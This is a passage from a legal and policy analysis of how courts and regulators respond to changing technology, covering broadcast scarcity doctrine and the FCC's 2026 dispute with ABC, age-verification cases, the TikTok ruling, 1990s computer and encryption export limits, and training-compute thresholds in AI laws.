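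Coase's point explains why the growth in the table has had so little effect on the law. White's test in *Red Lion* compares the number of applicants with the number of frequencies, but a free and valuable license will always attract more applicants than there are licenses. If the government gave away beachfront lots, they would run short too, however long the coast. The shortage that the test measures is therefore largely a result of the price, and engineers can do little to reduce it.

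Congress eventually accepted Coase's proposal for most of the spectrum. It authorized auctions in 1993 and extended them to new commercial broadcast stations in 1997. Most owners of older stations bought them from previous owners, but the original licenses were free, and the FCC now makes that its main argument. In a public notice of May 28, the FCC (2026) pointed out that a 2017 auction of television frequencies for wireless use raised $19.8 billion, while broadcasters pay nothing for theirs and owe the public something in exchange. This is a respectable argument for charging broadcasters rent, but it is less clear why it justifies supervising their programs instead.

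### Waiting for a signal

By the early 1980s cable had reached a large share of homes, and critics including the FCC's chairman said that broadcast channels were no longer scarce. The Court addressed this argument in *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), which struck down a ban on editorials by public stations that took federal grants. Justice William Brennan acknowledged the criticism in a footnote but wrote that the Court would not rethink its approach without "some signal from Congress or the FCC" that technology had advanced far enough. In the next footnote he added that if the FCC showed that the fairness doctrine was reducing speech, the justices would have to reconsider its constitutional basis.

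In the broadcasting cases, the justices waited for the regulator whose power was in question to agree that technology had changed things, which is an odd way to protect a right. In the Fourth Amendment cases, they decided for themselves when phones had changed things.

In 1985 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reported that the fairness doctrine made stations avoid controversial subjects, and that the growth in outlets had removed the need for it. It kept enforcing the doctrine, partly because it wasn't sure whether Congress had made it law in 1959. In 1987 Congress passed a bill that would have clearly made it law, but President Reagan vetoed it. That August the FCC dropped the doctrine in a dispute over a Syracuse television station's advertisements for a nuclear power plant. It said that the Constitution required it to do so, and that the courts should treat broadcasters like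 newspapers.

When a regulator stops enforcing a rule, lawsuits about it also end. In 1989 an appeals court upheld the FCC's repeal of the fairness doctrine as reasonable policy, without reaching the constitutional question. In 2000 a court ordered the FCC to drop the personal-attack and political-editorial rules, which *Red Lion* had upheld. The Supreme Court had asked for a signal that broadcast regulation might need revision, but after it received one, it had no case in which to act on it.

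The Court has limited where the *Red Lion* precedent applies. When the government defended a 1992 law requiring cable systems to carry local broadcast stations, it asked for the *Red Lion* standard, which is easier to meet. Justice Kennedy rejected that standard in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) because cable channels don't interfere with one another and there might soon be no practical limit on how many a system could carry. The government also argued that the cable operator controls the only wire into the house. Kennedy thought this mattered, but he wrote that a market failure did not justify the broadcast standard, just as it had not for newspapers. He applied intermediate scrutiny because the law did not depend on the content of speech, and the Court upheld the law in 1997. That year the Court also declined to apply the broadcast standard to the internet.

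Kennedy noted that many people thought the scarcity rationale had never made sense, but he left it in place. As a result, the protection speech receives depends on how it is delivered. A comedian's monologue has less protection when ABC broadcasts it over the air than when the same viewer watches it an hour later on YouTube.

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), a case about celebrities swearing at televised award shows, the Supreme Court decided only that the FCC had adequately explained its tougher policy. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed, but wrote separately to challenge the weaker First Amendment protection given to broadcasters. He wrote that *Red Lion* and *Pacifica* "were unconvincing when they were issued" and had become more so. He noted that the number of stations had grown from 7,411 in 1969 to 15,273 in 2004, and that most households no longer depended on an antenna. When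 the dispute returned to the Court in 2012, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that *Pacifica* had been wrong from the beginning. Neither opinion had majority support.

*Red Lion* therefore still binds lower courts. The equal-time rule and most of the FCC's other powers over what stations broadcast depend on it.

### Carr's FCC

For most of the period after 1987, the FCC did little to regulate program content other than indecency. Brendan Carr, who became chairman in January 2025, told senators that the agency had "walked away from enforcing the public interest standard" and that it should enforce its rules on content. He revived complaints about how the big networks had covered the 2024 election. In March 2025 he opened an investigation into whether Disney, which owns ABC, discriminated in hiring through its diversity programs.

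That September, Carr objected to remarks by ABC's late-night host, Jimmy Kimmel. Carr warned that companies could find ways to "take action" on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead", according to ABC's later complaint (ABC, 2026). ABC took the show off the air for several days.

Since 1959 the law has exempted genuine news interviews from the equal-time rule, and stations had long treated talk shows as covered by the exemption. In January 2026 the FCC issued guidance suggesting a narrower exemption, and it began to review the status of ABC's daytime program "The View". *Carr's FCC ABCs* (Jacobson, 2026) describes a campaign by the network to rally viewers behind the exemption.

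Then, on April 28, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for license renewal within thirty days. *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling* (Commander, 2026) reports that the renewals were not due to start until at least 2028. The agency gave the discrimination inquiry as its reason, but President Trump had publicly objected to another Kimmel joke the day before. In July, Carr added that the network's decision not to carry a presidential address might count against renewal, according to Reason's *Brendan Carr says ABC's refusal to air a Trump speech could affect* (2026).

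The FCC set out its legal theory in its May notice, where it described spectrum as "bound by the limits of physics", cited *Red Lion* repeatedly, and contrasted broadcasters with newspapers and streamers, which need no license. It put most weight on television, which has fewer channels than radio. This distinction is politically convenient, since conservatives dominate talk radio. Terry and Ugland, in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (2026), find uneven treatment of late-night television and talk radio under the equal-time rule.

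The notice also reverses the signal the FCC sent in the 1980s. A justice who still wanted to follow Brennan's footnote would find that the FCC had declared scarcity over and then, thirty-nine years later, declared it permanent, even though the number of stations had grown by more than half in between. The reversal reflects a change in the commission's membership, which is a good reason for courts not to leave the question to the commission.

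ABC sued in August. The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026) cited *Red Lion* to argue that nobody has a First Amendment right to a license. Most of the motion concerned motive. It pointed out that the Disney inquiry began months before Carr said anything about Kimmel, that Disney had sent the agency an inadequate answer a week before the April order, and that another broadcaster had received a similar order the day before ABC did. These are fair points about why the inquiry started, but they are weaker on why the FCC chose that week to put the licenses at stake, using a power that, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), the agency had not invoked in more than fifty years.

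On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan halted the review with a preliminary injunction. She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing retaliation for its speech, and that the risk of losing a license would deter an ordinary broadcaster from speaking freely. "This is not a close case," she wrote. Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that she refused a broader order barring any formal or informal pressure, because ABC had not specified what future threats it feared. The FCC called the ruling wrong on the facts and the law.

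AliKhan could rule for ABC without questioning the scarcity rationale because White had limited it. He wrote that government censorship of a particular program, or an official view dominating the air, "would raise more serious First Amendment issues", and the case before him involved neither. The government's power to make a station share its frequency doesn't imply that officials may punish the station for a joke.

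The equal-time dispute is more likely to test *Red Lion* itself, because the equal-time rule requires broadcasters to share airtime and the Court in *Red Lion* expressly compared it with the reply rules. According to the newsletter *ANTENNA 2026.05* (2026), ABC relies on *Tornillo* and argues that it makes no sense to impose the duty only on broadcasters when viewers can turn to cable, podcasts and streaming. If the FCC rules against "The View", the network could take that argument to an appeals court and then to the Supreme Court. The appeals court would have to reject the argument or find a reason not to apply *Red Lion*.

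## The internet, age checks and TikTok

The Supreme Court ruled on the internet much earlier in the technology's life than it had on film. Congress passed its first law against indecency online in February 1996, about three years after the first popular web browser appeared, and the Court struck down the law's main provisions sixteen months later in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). The government had relied partly on the indecency rule for broadcasters, but the Court refused to extend that rule and gave the internet as much protection as newspapers have.

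### The network in 1996

The Communications Decency Act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending an "indecent" message to a person under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" sexual material online where a minor could see it. Checking ages, for instance by asking for a credit card, was a defense. A special three-judge court made 410 findings of fact, 356 of which both sides had already agreed on.

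Justice Stevens opened the Supreme Court's opinion with several pages of these findings, explaining what email, chat rooms and search engines were. The number of host computers had grown from about 300 in 1981 to 9.4 million in 1996. Anyone with a phone line could publish to the roughly 40 million people online, a number the government expected to reach 200 million by 1999.

Stevens, who had written the 1978 opinion on indecent radio, listed three reasons the Court had given for treating broadcasters differently: the long history of regulation, the shortage of frequencies when broadcasting began, and the way programs enter the home uninvited. He found that none of them applied to the internet. No agency had supervised it as the FCC supervised radio, and its capacity was cheap and nearly unlimited. Users rarely came across sexual material by accident, because they had to take several deliberate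 steps to reach it and almost always saw a warning first. A child needed some skill and the ability to read to find it.

Room to publish online is plainly not scarce now, but the finding that users seldom come across material by accident no longer fits well. TikTok shows people a stream of videos that software has picked and that they did not search for. A court that wanted to revive the comparison with broadcasting would probably start with this change.

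Because the law singled out speech for its content, the Court applied strict scrutiny, and the law failed that test. Nobody had an effective way to check ages in email or chat rooms. Credit-card checks would have shut out adults without a card and forced many nonprofit sites to close. The trial judges expected parents to have reasonably effective blocking software soon, which would restrict adults much less than the law did. One of those judges, Stewart Dalzell, would have barred Congress from regulating online indecency at all, but the challengers did not press that argument in the Supreme Court.

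Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, agreed with most of the result, but for different reasons. She saw the law as an attempt to create adult zones online, like the back room of a bookshop. She thought such zones were constitutional if adults could get in and minors had no right to see the material. Most of the law failed because most sites in 1997 could not tell who was an adult. But she stressed that she was judging the internet "as it exists today". On her approach, a better way of checking ages could make a similar law valid later, with no change in doctrine.

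### Filters instead of age checks

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which was much narrower. It covered only commercial web content that was "harmful to minors", a category the Supreme Court had recognized in 1968. Roughly, this is sexual material that adults have a right to see but minors do not, because it would be legally obscene if judged by its appeal to minors and its value for them. The law again gave a defense to sites that checked ages.

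In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Court applied strict scrutiny again and kept the law on hold by five votes to four. Eidelman (2025), in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, sets out the reasoning. Filters on a home computer restrict speech at the receiving end, so an adult can switch them off, and they also block foreign sites, which an American statute may not reach. Children could get around an age check with their own credit card. Congress couldn't require parents to install filters, but it could encourage parents to do so. Justice Thomas joined this opinion.

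The trial judge's findings dated from early 1999, and the internet had changed a great deal in the five years since, so the justices sent the case back for a trial with current facts. The trial court again favored filters over the law, which never took effect.

In 2004 the Court dealt with a fast-growing technology by keeping the legal test the same and asking for new facts to apply it to.

### The Texas law

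Texas passed H.B. 1181 in 2023. It requires commercial websites to verify that every visitor is at least 18 if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The sites, or someone they hire, can check ages using government identification or a commercial method based on transaction records.

The three courts that considered the law each applied a different level of scrutiny. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age checks. The Fifth Circuit applied rational-basis review, the easiest test for a law to pass, and allowed them. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and upheld the age checks by six votes to three.

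| | Communications Decency Act (1996) | Child Online Protection Act (1998) | Texas H.B. 1181 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | "Indecent" or "patently offensive" | Harmful to minors, posted commercially | Commercial sites more than one-third harmful to minors |
| Age checks | A defense | A defense | A direct requirement |
| Penalty | Criminal | Criminal | Civil, up to $10,000 a day and up to $250,000 more if minors get in |
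| Scrutiny | Strict | Strict | Intermediate |
| Result | Main provisions struck down, 1997 | Blocked, 2004 | Age checks upheld, 2025 |

Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that if a state may keep minors from seeing this material, it must be able to find out who is a minor. Shops have long asked for identification before selling it, as they do for certain medicines, and states check ages for handgun purchases and voter registration. He concluded that adults have no First Amendment right to avoid proving their age, so the burden on them is only incidental to a lawful restriction on children. He also worried that strict scrutiny would endanger ID requirements in shops, and that judges who upheld those requirements under strict scrutiny would weaken the test.

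Thomas distinguished the earlier cases by classifying both federal laws as outright bans on speech between adults, with age checks available only as a defense, whereas the Texas law merely attaches a condition. That is a fair reading of the 1996 law, which covered chat rooms where nobody could check ages, so the defense was useless to many speakers. It is much less convincing for the 1998 law, which covered commercial websites showing the same category of material as the Texas law. A site that checked its visitors' ages was safe under both. The federal law differed in that it carried a possible prison sentence and required the site's owner to prove the defense.

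### How much the growth mattered

Thomas also argued that the internet had changed. In 1999, only two in five American households had home internet access. Fox News' *Texas vs. porn sites case is about protecting children* (2025) reports the opinion's figures for 2024, when 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone and 93 percent reported frequent internet use. Thomas added that Pornhub published 1.36 million hours of new video in 2019, more than 150 years' worth. He described the internet of the older cases as "more of a prototype than a finished product", a line that National Review's *Court Upholds Texas Age-Verification Law for Porn Websites* quotes in its approving summary.

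The figures on access compare households with teenagers, and even taken at face value they show that access has a little more than doubled. Connection speeds have grown far more. A dial-up modem received at most 56 kilobits a second, and a phone connection of 50 megabits a second is about 900 times as fast, so a child can now watch video that would once have taken hours to download.

Growth in access made it easier for Thomas to set the old cases aside, but it does not seem to have decided the case. His main argument, that a power to exclude minors includes a power to check ages, would have worked equally well in 1997. On whether age checks scare adults away, he relied on the "decades-long history" of some pornographic sites using them, which suggests that the checks were not new.

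A comparison with video games also suggests that the legal category of the speech mattered most. In 2011 the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent games to minors, because minors have a right to violent material but not to obscenity. Games have since spread to the same phones and become far more realistic. *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the Texas case, argues that the majority's reasoning could not support age checks for violent games however they developed, since it applies only to speech that adults may see and minors may not. At present, sexual material is the only such speech.

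Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* explains that when the Court decided the earlier cases, age checks did not appear to be the least restrictive way to protect children, given what filters and age checks could then do. Adults without credit cards could not get in, and small sites could not afford the checks. Companies now sell age checks as a service and have more ways to do them. O'Connor had been waiting for that change, and it might have supported the Texas law more directly than figures on how many teenagers own phones.

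### Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, did not dispute that Texas may keep pornography from children. She argued for strict scrutiny because the law covers speech that adults have a right to see, makes it harder for them to see it, and does so because of its content. "Case closed," she wrote (Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*). She rejected the distinction between banning speech and burdening it, since the First Amendment also stops governments from making speech hard to reach. Identifying yourself to a pornographic site is a larger burden than showing a driver's license to a shop assistant who will forget it, because it can leave a record of what you watched.

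Events in Texas partly support her on bans and burdens. Pornhub stopped serving the state, so even adults there who were willing to show identification could no longer use the site. That was the company's choice, but when a business refuses to meet a legal condition, the effect on its customers is much the same as a ban.

Kagan thought the law might well survive strict scrutiny, which need not be "a death sentence". Texas would have had to show that it had limited no more adult speech than necessary, and it could have done so with evidence that filters fail on phones or that children get around them. Technological change therefore mattered more under her test than under Thomas's. Under his test, intermediate scrutiny, Texas did not need to prove that filters had become inadequate, although that is probably what people most want to know about the law.

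Thomas's approach has the practical advantage of letting states act without a trial over software that will be out of date by the time an appeals court rules. The 1998 law was in the courts for a decade.

Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. The law professor Noah Feldman (2025) sees it and the TikTok decision as the start of an era in which the justices accept more regulation of online speech. Eidelman, one of the challengers' lawyers, considers the reasoning outcome-driven but its reach small, and notes that a site might still win if Texas made it check ages for all its content, including non-sexual material. At least 25 states had similar laws by 2025. Calvert (2025), in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, stressed the decision's narrowness because Mississippi was then defending a law requiring age checks and parental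 consent online. The Court let Mississippi enforce that law during the lawsuit, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

### TikTok's 170 million users

Five months before the Texas decision, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court had named a platform's size as one reason for treating it differently. The case concerned a 2024 statute that barred American companies from distributing or updating TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of it. TikTok had more than 170 million users in the United States, who uploaded more than 5.5 billion videos in 2023. It could collect their locations, private messages and contact lists, and the Chinese government could demand the data under Chinese law.

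In an unsigned opinion, the justices applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. They reasoned that Congress's goal of keeping data away from China had nothing to do with what people say in videos. Judges are usually suspicious of laws that single out one speaker, but the Court found that TikTok's "scale and susceptibility to foreign adversary control", together with the sensitive data it collects, justified treating it differently.

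TikTok's size could not have justified the law by itself, because American platforms of similar size also collect a great deal of data. The more people use TikTok, the more Americans' data China could obtain, but also the more speech a shutdown would silence. The Court acknowledged that an effective ban on a platform with 170 million users burdens their expression. With a tenth as many users, both the threat and the loss of speech would have been smaller, and it is hard to say how that would have affected the outcome. The same statute lets the president designate other foreign-controlled apps only if they have more than a million monthly users, but it names TikTok directly, so the Court never had to consider that threshold.

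The justices received the applications on December 16, heard argument on January 10 and ruled on January 17, two days before the law took effect. They tried to keep the ruling narrow. They assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They did not rule on the government's other justification, that China might secretly manipulate what Americans see, because they concluded that Congress would have passed the law because of the data concerns alone. They emphasized the "inherent narrowness" of the holding and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate inquiry. They also quoted Justice Frankfurter's 1944 advice, given about airplanes and radio, not to "embarrass the future".

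Justice Sotomayor saw no need to assume that the First Amendment applied, because the Court's precedents had already established that it did. Justice Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the majority had not accepted the manipulation argument, because one man's covert manipulation "is another's 'editorial discretion'". But he thought the law served a compelling interest and was properly tailored. The appeals court had also upheld the law, assuming that strict scrutiny applied. The level of scrutiny made little difference here, although it had decided the fate of the Texas law in the lower courts.

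TikTok went offline for less than a day. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 ByteDance moved the American app into a new venture, keeping a stake of just under a fifth.

### Who chooses the feed

Gorsuch's remark about editors refers to an argument the Court had taken up six months earlier in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The Texas law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly U.S. users. Its defenders argued that a few companies had gained so much control over public debate that the state could make them carry views they disliked.

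Kagan's majority opinion rejected that argument for products like Facebook's main feed. A company that selects and orders posts is compiling other people's speech into its own product, much as a newspaper does when it chooses letters and columns. Kagan relied on the 1974 case about the *Miami Herald*, where the newspaper's local dominance had made no difference either. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered, such as direct messages. It also did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards set by the company.

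Justice Barrett joined the opinion but wrote separately about that last kind of feed. If people at a company decide to remove a certain kind of post and use an algorithm to find it, she thought, the First Amendment protects their choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool determine what counts as hateful. She suggested that foreign control of a platform might matter too, which became the main issue in the TikTok case. Justice Alito, joined by Thomas and Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt about AI, noting that programmers may not understand why their systems decide as they do.

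Under Barrett's question, a platform's protection depends on how much of the judgment its people keep. As moderation software improves, a company can get the same feed with vaguer instructions, so a better tool could leave it with a weaker claim to protection. That would be odd, because newspaper owners have always been able to hire an editor, give hardly any instructions and keep full press protection. A platform can likewise choose its tool, test it and overrule it. The comparison weakens if nobody at the company could predict or explain what the tool removes, since it is then hard to identify a view the company meant to express. Barrett did not say how specific the instructions would have to be.

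## Numerical limits in statutes: computer exports and AI training compute

The Supreme Court refused in *Chatrie* to say how many hours of tracking make a search, but legislators and agencies often put numbers into law. A numerical limit lets people know in advance whether a rule applies to them. When the limit measures a fast-improving technology, though, it soon goes out of date, and legislators or agencies have to keep changing it. The United States had this problem in the 1990s with its limits on the computers that American companies could sell abroad.

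### Computers too fast to sell

Officials worried that countries such as Russia and China would use fast American computers to design weapons, so exporters needed a license for any machine above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *Export Controls*, a 1998 report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, explained that MTOPS measured a computer's raw speed, not how fast it would run a particular program.

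At the start of the 1990s, the U.S. government counted any computer above 195 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration announced an increase to 1,500 in 1993. In January 1996 it raised the threshold to 2,000 for most exports and sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no license, while Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy almost nothing. In the third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit at first depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian.

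| Change announced | Military buyers, third tier (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers, third tier (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Congress wrote a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) into a 1997 statute on computer exports, but allowed the president to change it if he justified each change in a report. By 1999 a desktop computer could exceed 2,000 MTOPS, and Apple promoted this in an advertisement that showed tanks surrounding its new Power Mac G4.

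The administration based its new limits on what it expected ordinary computers to be able to do soon. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) describes how the August 2000 limit was set. The fastest mass-market chip then ran at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected a 6,100 MTOPS chip that fall. Four of those chips would make a computer of about 24,000 MTOPS, and eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS were expected to be widely available early the next year. The president set the limit just above these machines, at 28,000, and replaced it within five months. The administration set the 190,000 limit in the same way. According to IT World Canada, it expected machines with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors to reach the market in large numbers in early 2002. A separate general limit stayed at 28,000 until December 2003, when the Commerce Department raised it to 190,000 too, according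 to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

### What the auditors found

GAO objected mainly that the limit applied to each machine separately. Anyone could buy many ordinary computers and link them into a cluster, and people had already built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. One of GAO's photographs shows a cluster at a research center in India, a third-tier country under the export rules. But scientists at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that running a cluster was harder than building one.

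GAO also found the unit itself "outdated and invalid". It depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and ignored how quickly the chip could fetch data from memory. A Commerce Department committee considered three replacements, none of which would have solved the clustering problem.

Its most damaging criticism was that the government had never worked out what the limits were for. Researchers had identified 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report covered only 22. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range the change had just freed for civilian buyers. In testimony that May, also titled *Export Controls* (2000), GAO had told senators that the executive branch had not clearly said which security interests it was protecting at each level.

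Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) made much the same complaint, because the report justifying a limit of 190,000 MTOPS concentrated on whether such computers were available. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, which counts trillions of operations per second and adjusts for the type of processor, and set the limit at 0.75. GAO still considered the justification incomplete in its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

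The limits were defined by computer speed, but officials adjusted them in response to the market. They stopped controlling a computer once it was on sale everywhere, much as *Kyllo* seems to let police use a device without a warrant once the public has it. The civilian limit for the third tier rose 27-fold in six years, in five steps. That is probably as close to gradual change as any law in this report has come, and it happened because the president could change the number without a new statute. It is less clear that the limits kept many computers away from their intended targets.

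### Forty bits and fifty-six

Encryption exports had a similar limit. Encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper has to try. From 1992 the government readily let companies export common software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possible keys, and mostly refused anything stronger.

In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found a 40-bit key protecting a Netscape web transaction in eight days, using about 120 workstations and two larger computers. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours. That month, the U.S. government began allowing 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many combinations, for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover the key. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation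 built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The government dropped most limits on key length in January 2000.

The 40-bit limit on exported encryption keys was clearly meant to let intelligence agencies read foreign messages. But the agencies' rivals could buy faster computers too, so the fixed limit gave customers of American software less secrecy every year.

### Three laws on AI training

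Legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which AI models are powerful enough to regulate. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models above 10^26. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier models.

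| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^25 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 |
| Revenue condition | None | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
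| Who can change the compute figure | European Commission | Legislature, with yearly advice | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 |
| Start date | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The European threshold is the most flexible of the three. A company whose model exceeds it must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. A company with a designated model must test it, reduce any serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft.

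California's threshold has no such exceptions. Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The act's civil penalties apply only to these larger developers, so the attorney general can't fine a company with $400 million in revenue for ignoring its duties.

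The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 also required more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). An amendment replaced most of that version with California's wording. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended text, lets a state office write rules and add reporting requirements but doesn't mention changing the compute figure.

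### Why operations, and what they miss

Compute appeals to legislators because a company can calculate it before training starts. For example, 20,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second perform 10^19 a second together, so they pass 10^26 operations after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. SB 53 therefore covers a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute, before anyone knows what the model can do. The act also directs the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to favor tests that are simple, that companies can apply early and that outsiders can verify.

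The case for setting legal limits by training compute also depends on more operations producing a more capable model. That was a good rule of thumb for years, but there are at least three ways to make a model more capable without using more training operations.

Developers can get the same result from fewer operations, most importantly by using better algorithms. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a large one's output. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the operations. California counts any fine-tuning that a developer adds to an existing model, but a distilled model is a new one, so the larger model's compute probably doesn't count toward it. The EU counts the compute used to generate the training text, but apparently not the compute used to train the model that wrote it. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*,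 New York's original law addressed this by covering some models with abilities similar to a larger model's if their compute cost more than $5 million. The March amendment dropped that clause to match California's law.

The remaining way around a limit on training compute is to use more compute after training. A model that works on a problem for an hour usually does better than the same model answering at once, and a company can run thousands of copies together. GAO found the same gap in 2000, when export rules limited each computer separately and buyers linked several together.

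### Kaplan's figures

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports this. The totals include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results.

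Some of the world's most capable models fall below the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs that California and New York chose to identify such models. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He added that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. California's SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

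This also undermines the idea that outsiders can verify compute. Companies usually keep the figure secret, and independent estimates of Anthropic's were too high.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures very bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If he is right, the threshold still covers the strongest models but misses those just below them.

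### How fast a line goes out of date

Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result sixfold every year. After *t* years, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs 10^26 divided by 6^*t*. For 10^25 operations to be enough, 6^*t* has to equal 10:

*t* = log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months

If the compute needed to match a given model fell threefold a year, a tenfold reduction would take 25 months. At tenfold a year, it would take 12. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a little over 14 months before Kaplan's post. At the sixfold rate, a developer could, by the time of the post, match a September 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.2 × 10^25.

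The calculation is slightly oversimplified. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. If companies measure the sixfold gain on their largest runs, a developer working at 10^25 would gain less from the same improvements, and the wait would be longer than 15 months.

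Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. On these numbers, that would roughly restore the level of capability the threshold captured when SB 53 passed, but it would need another tenfold cut about 15 months later. To keep it at that level, legislators would have to lower the figure by about 14 percent a month, while California's Department of Technology makes recommendations only once a year and the legislature must then pass a bill. Export limits had to rise because ordinary computers kept exceeding them, whereas an AI limit would have to fall because developers keep training powerful models with less compute.

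Cheaper chips, however, are an argument against a lower threshold, because as compute gets less expensive, more companies can afford 10^25 operations and would be covered. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this objection on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times above the proposed threshold, and warned that the costs would fall on smaller developers. Kaplan's figures, from four days later, seriously weaken his first point, because they show that many leading models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold. His concern about smaller developers is stronger, and the answer to it depends on how a law defines a large developer.

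### Measuring ability, or money

The obvious alternative to a compute limit is to regulate a model by what it can do. SB 53 combines the two. Compute determines which models the act covers, and each large developer then sets its own thresholds for the capabilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous. This lets companies update their tests quickly, but it also lets them decide what level of capability counts as dangerous.

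A statute that regulates an ability directly needs a way to test for it. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that there is no good way to score AI ability, because a point on a benchmark doesn't stand for a fixed amount of ability the way a degree Celsius stands for a fixed difference in temperature. This is a serious problem for graphing AI progress but less serious for legislation, which needs only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a model gives a novice expert-level help with making a biological weapon.

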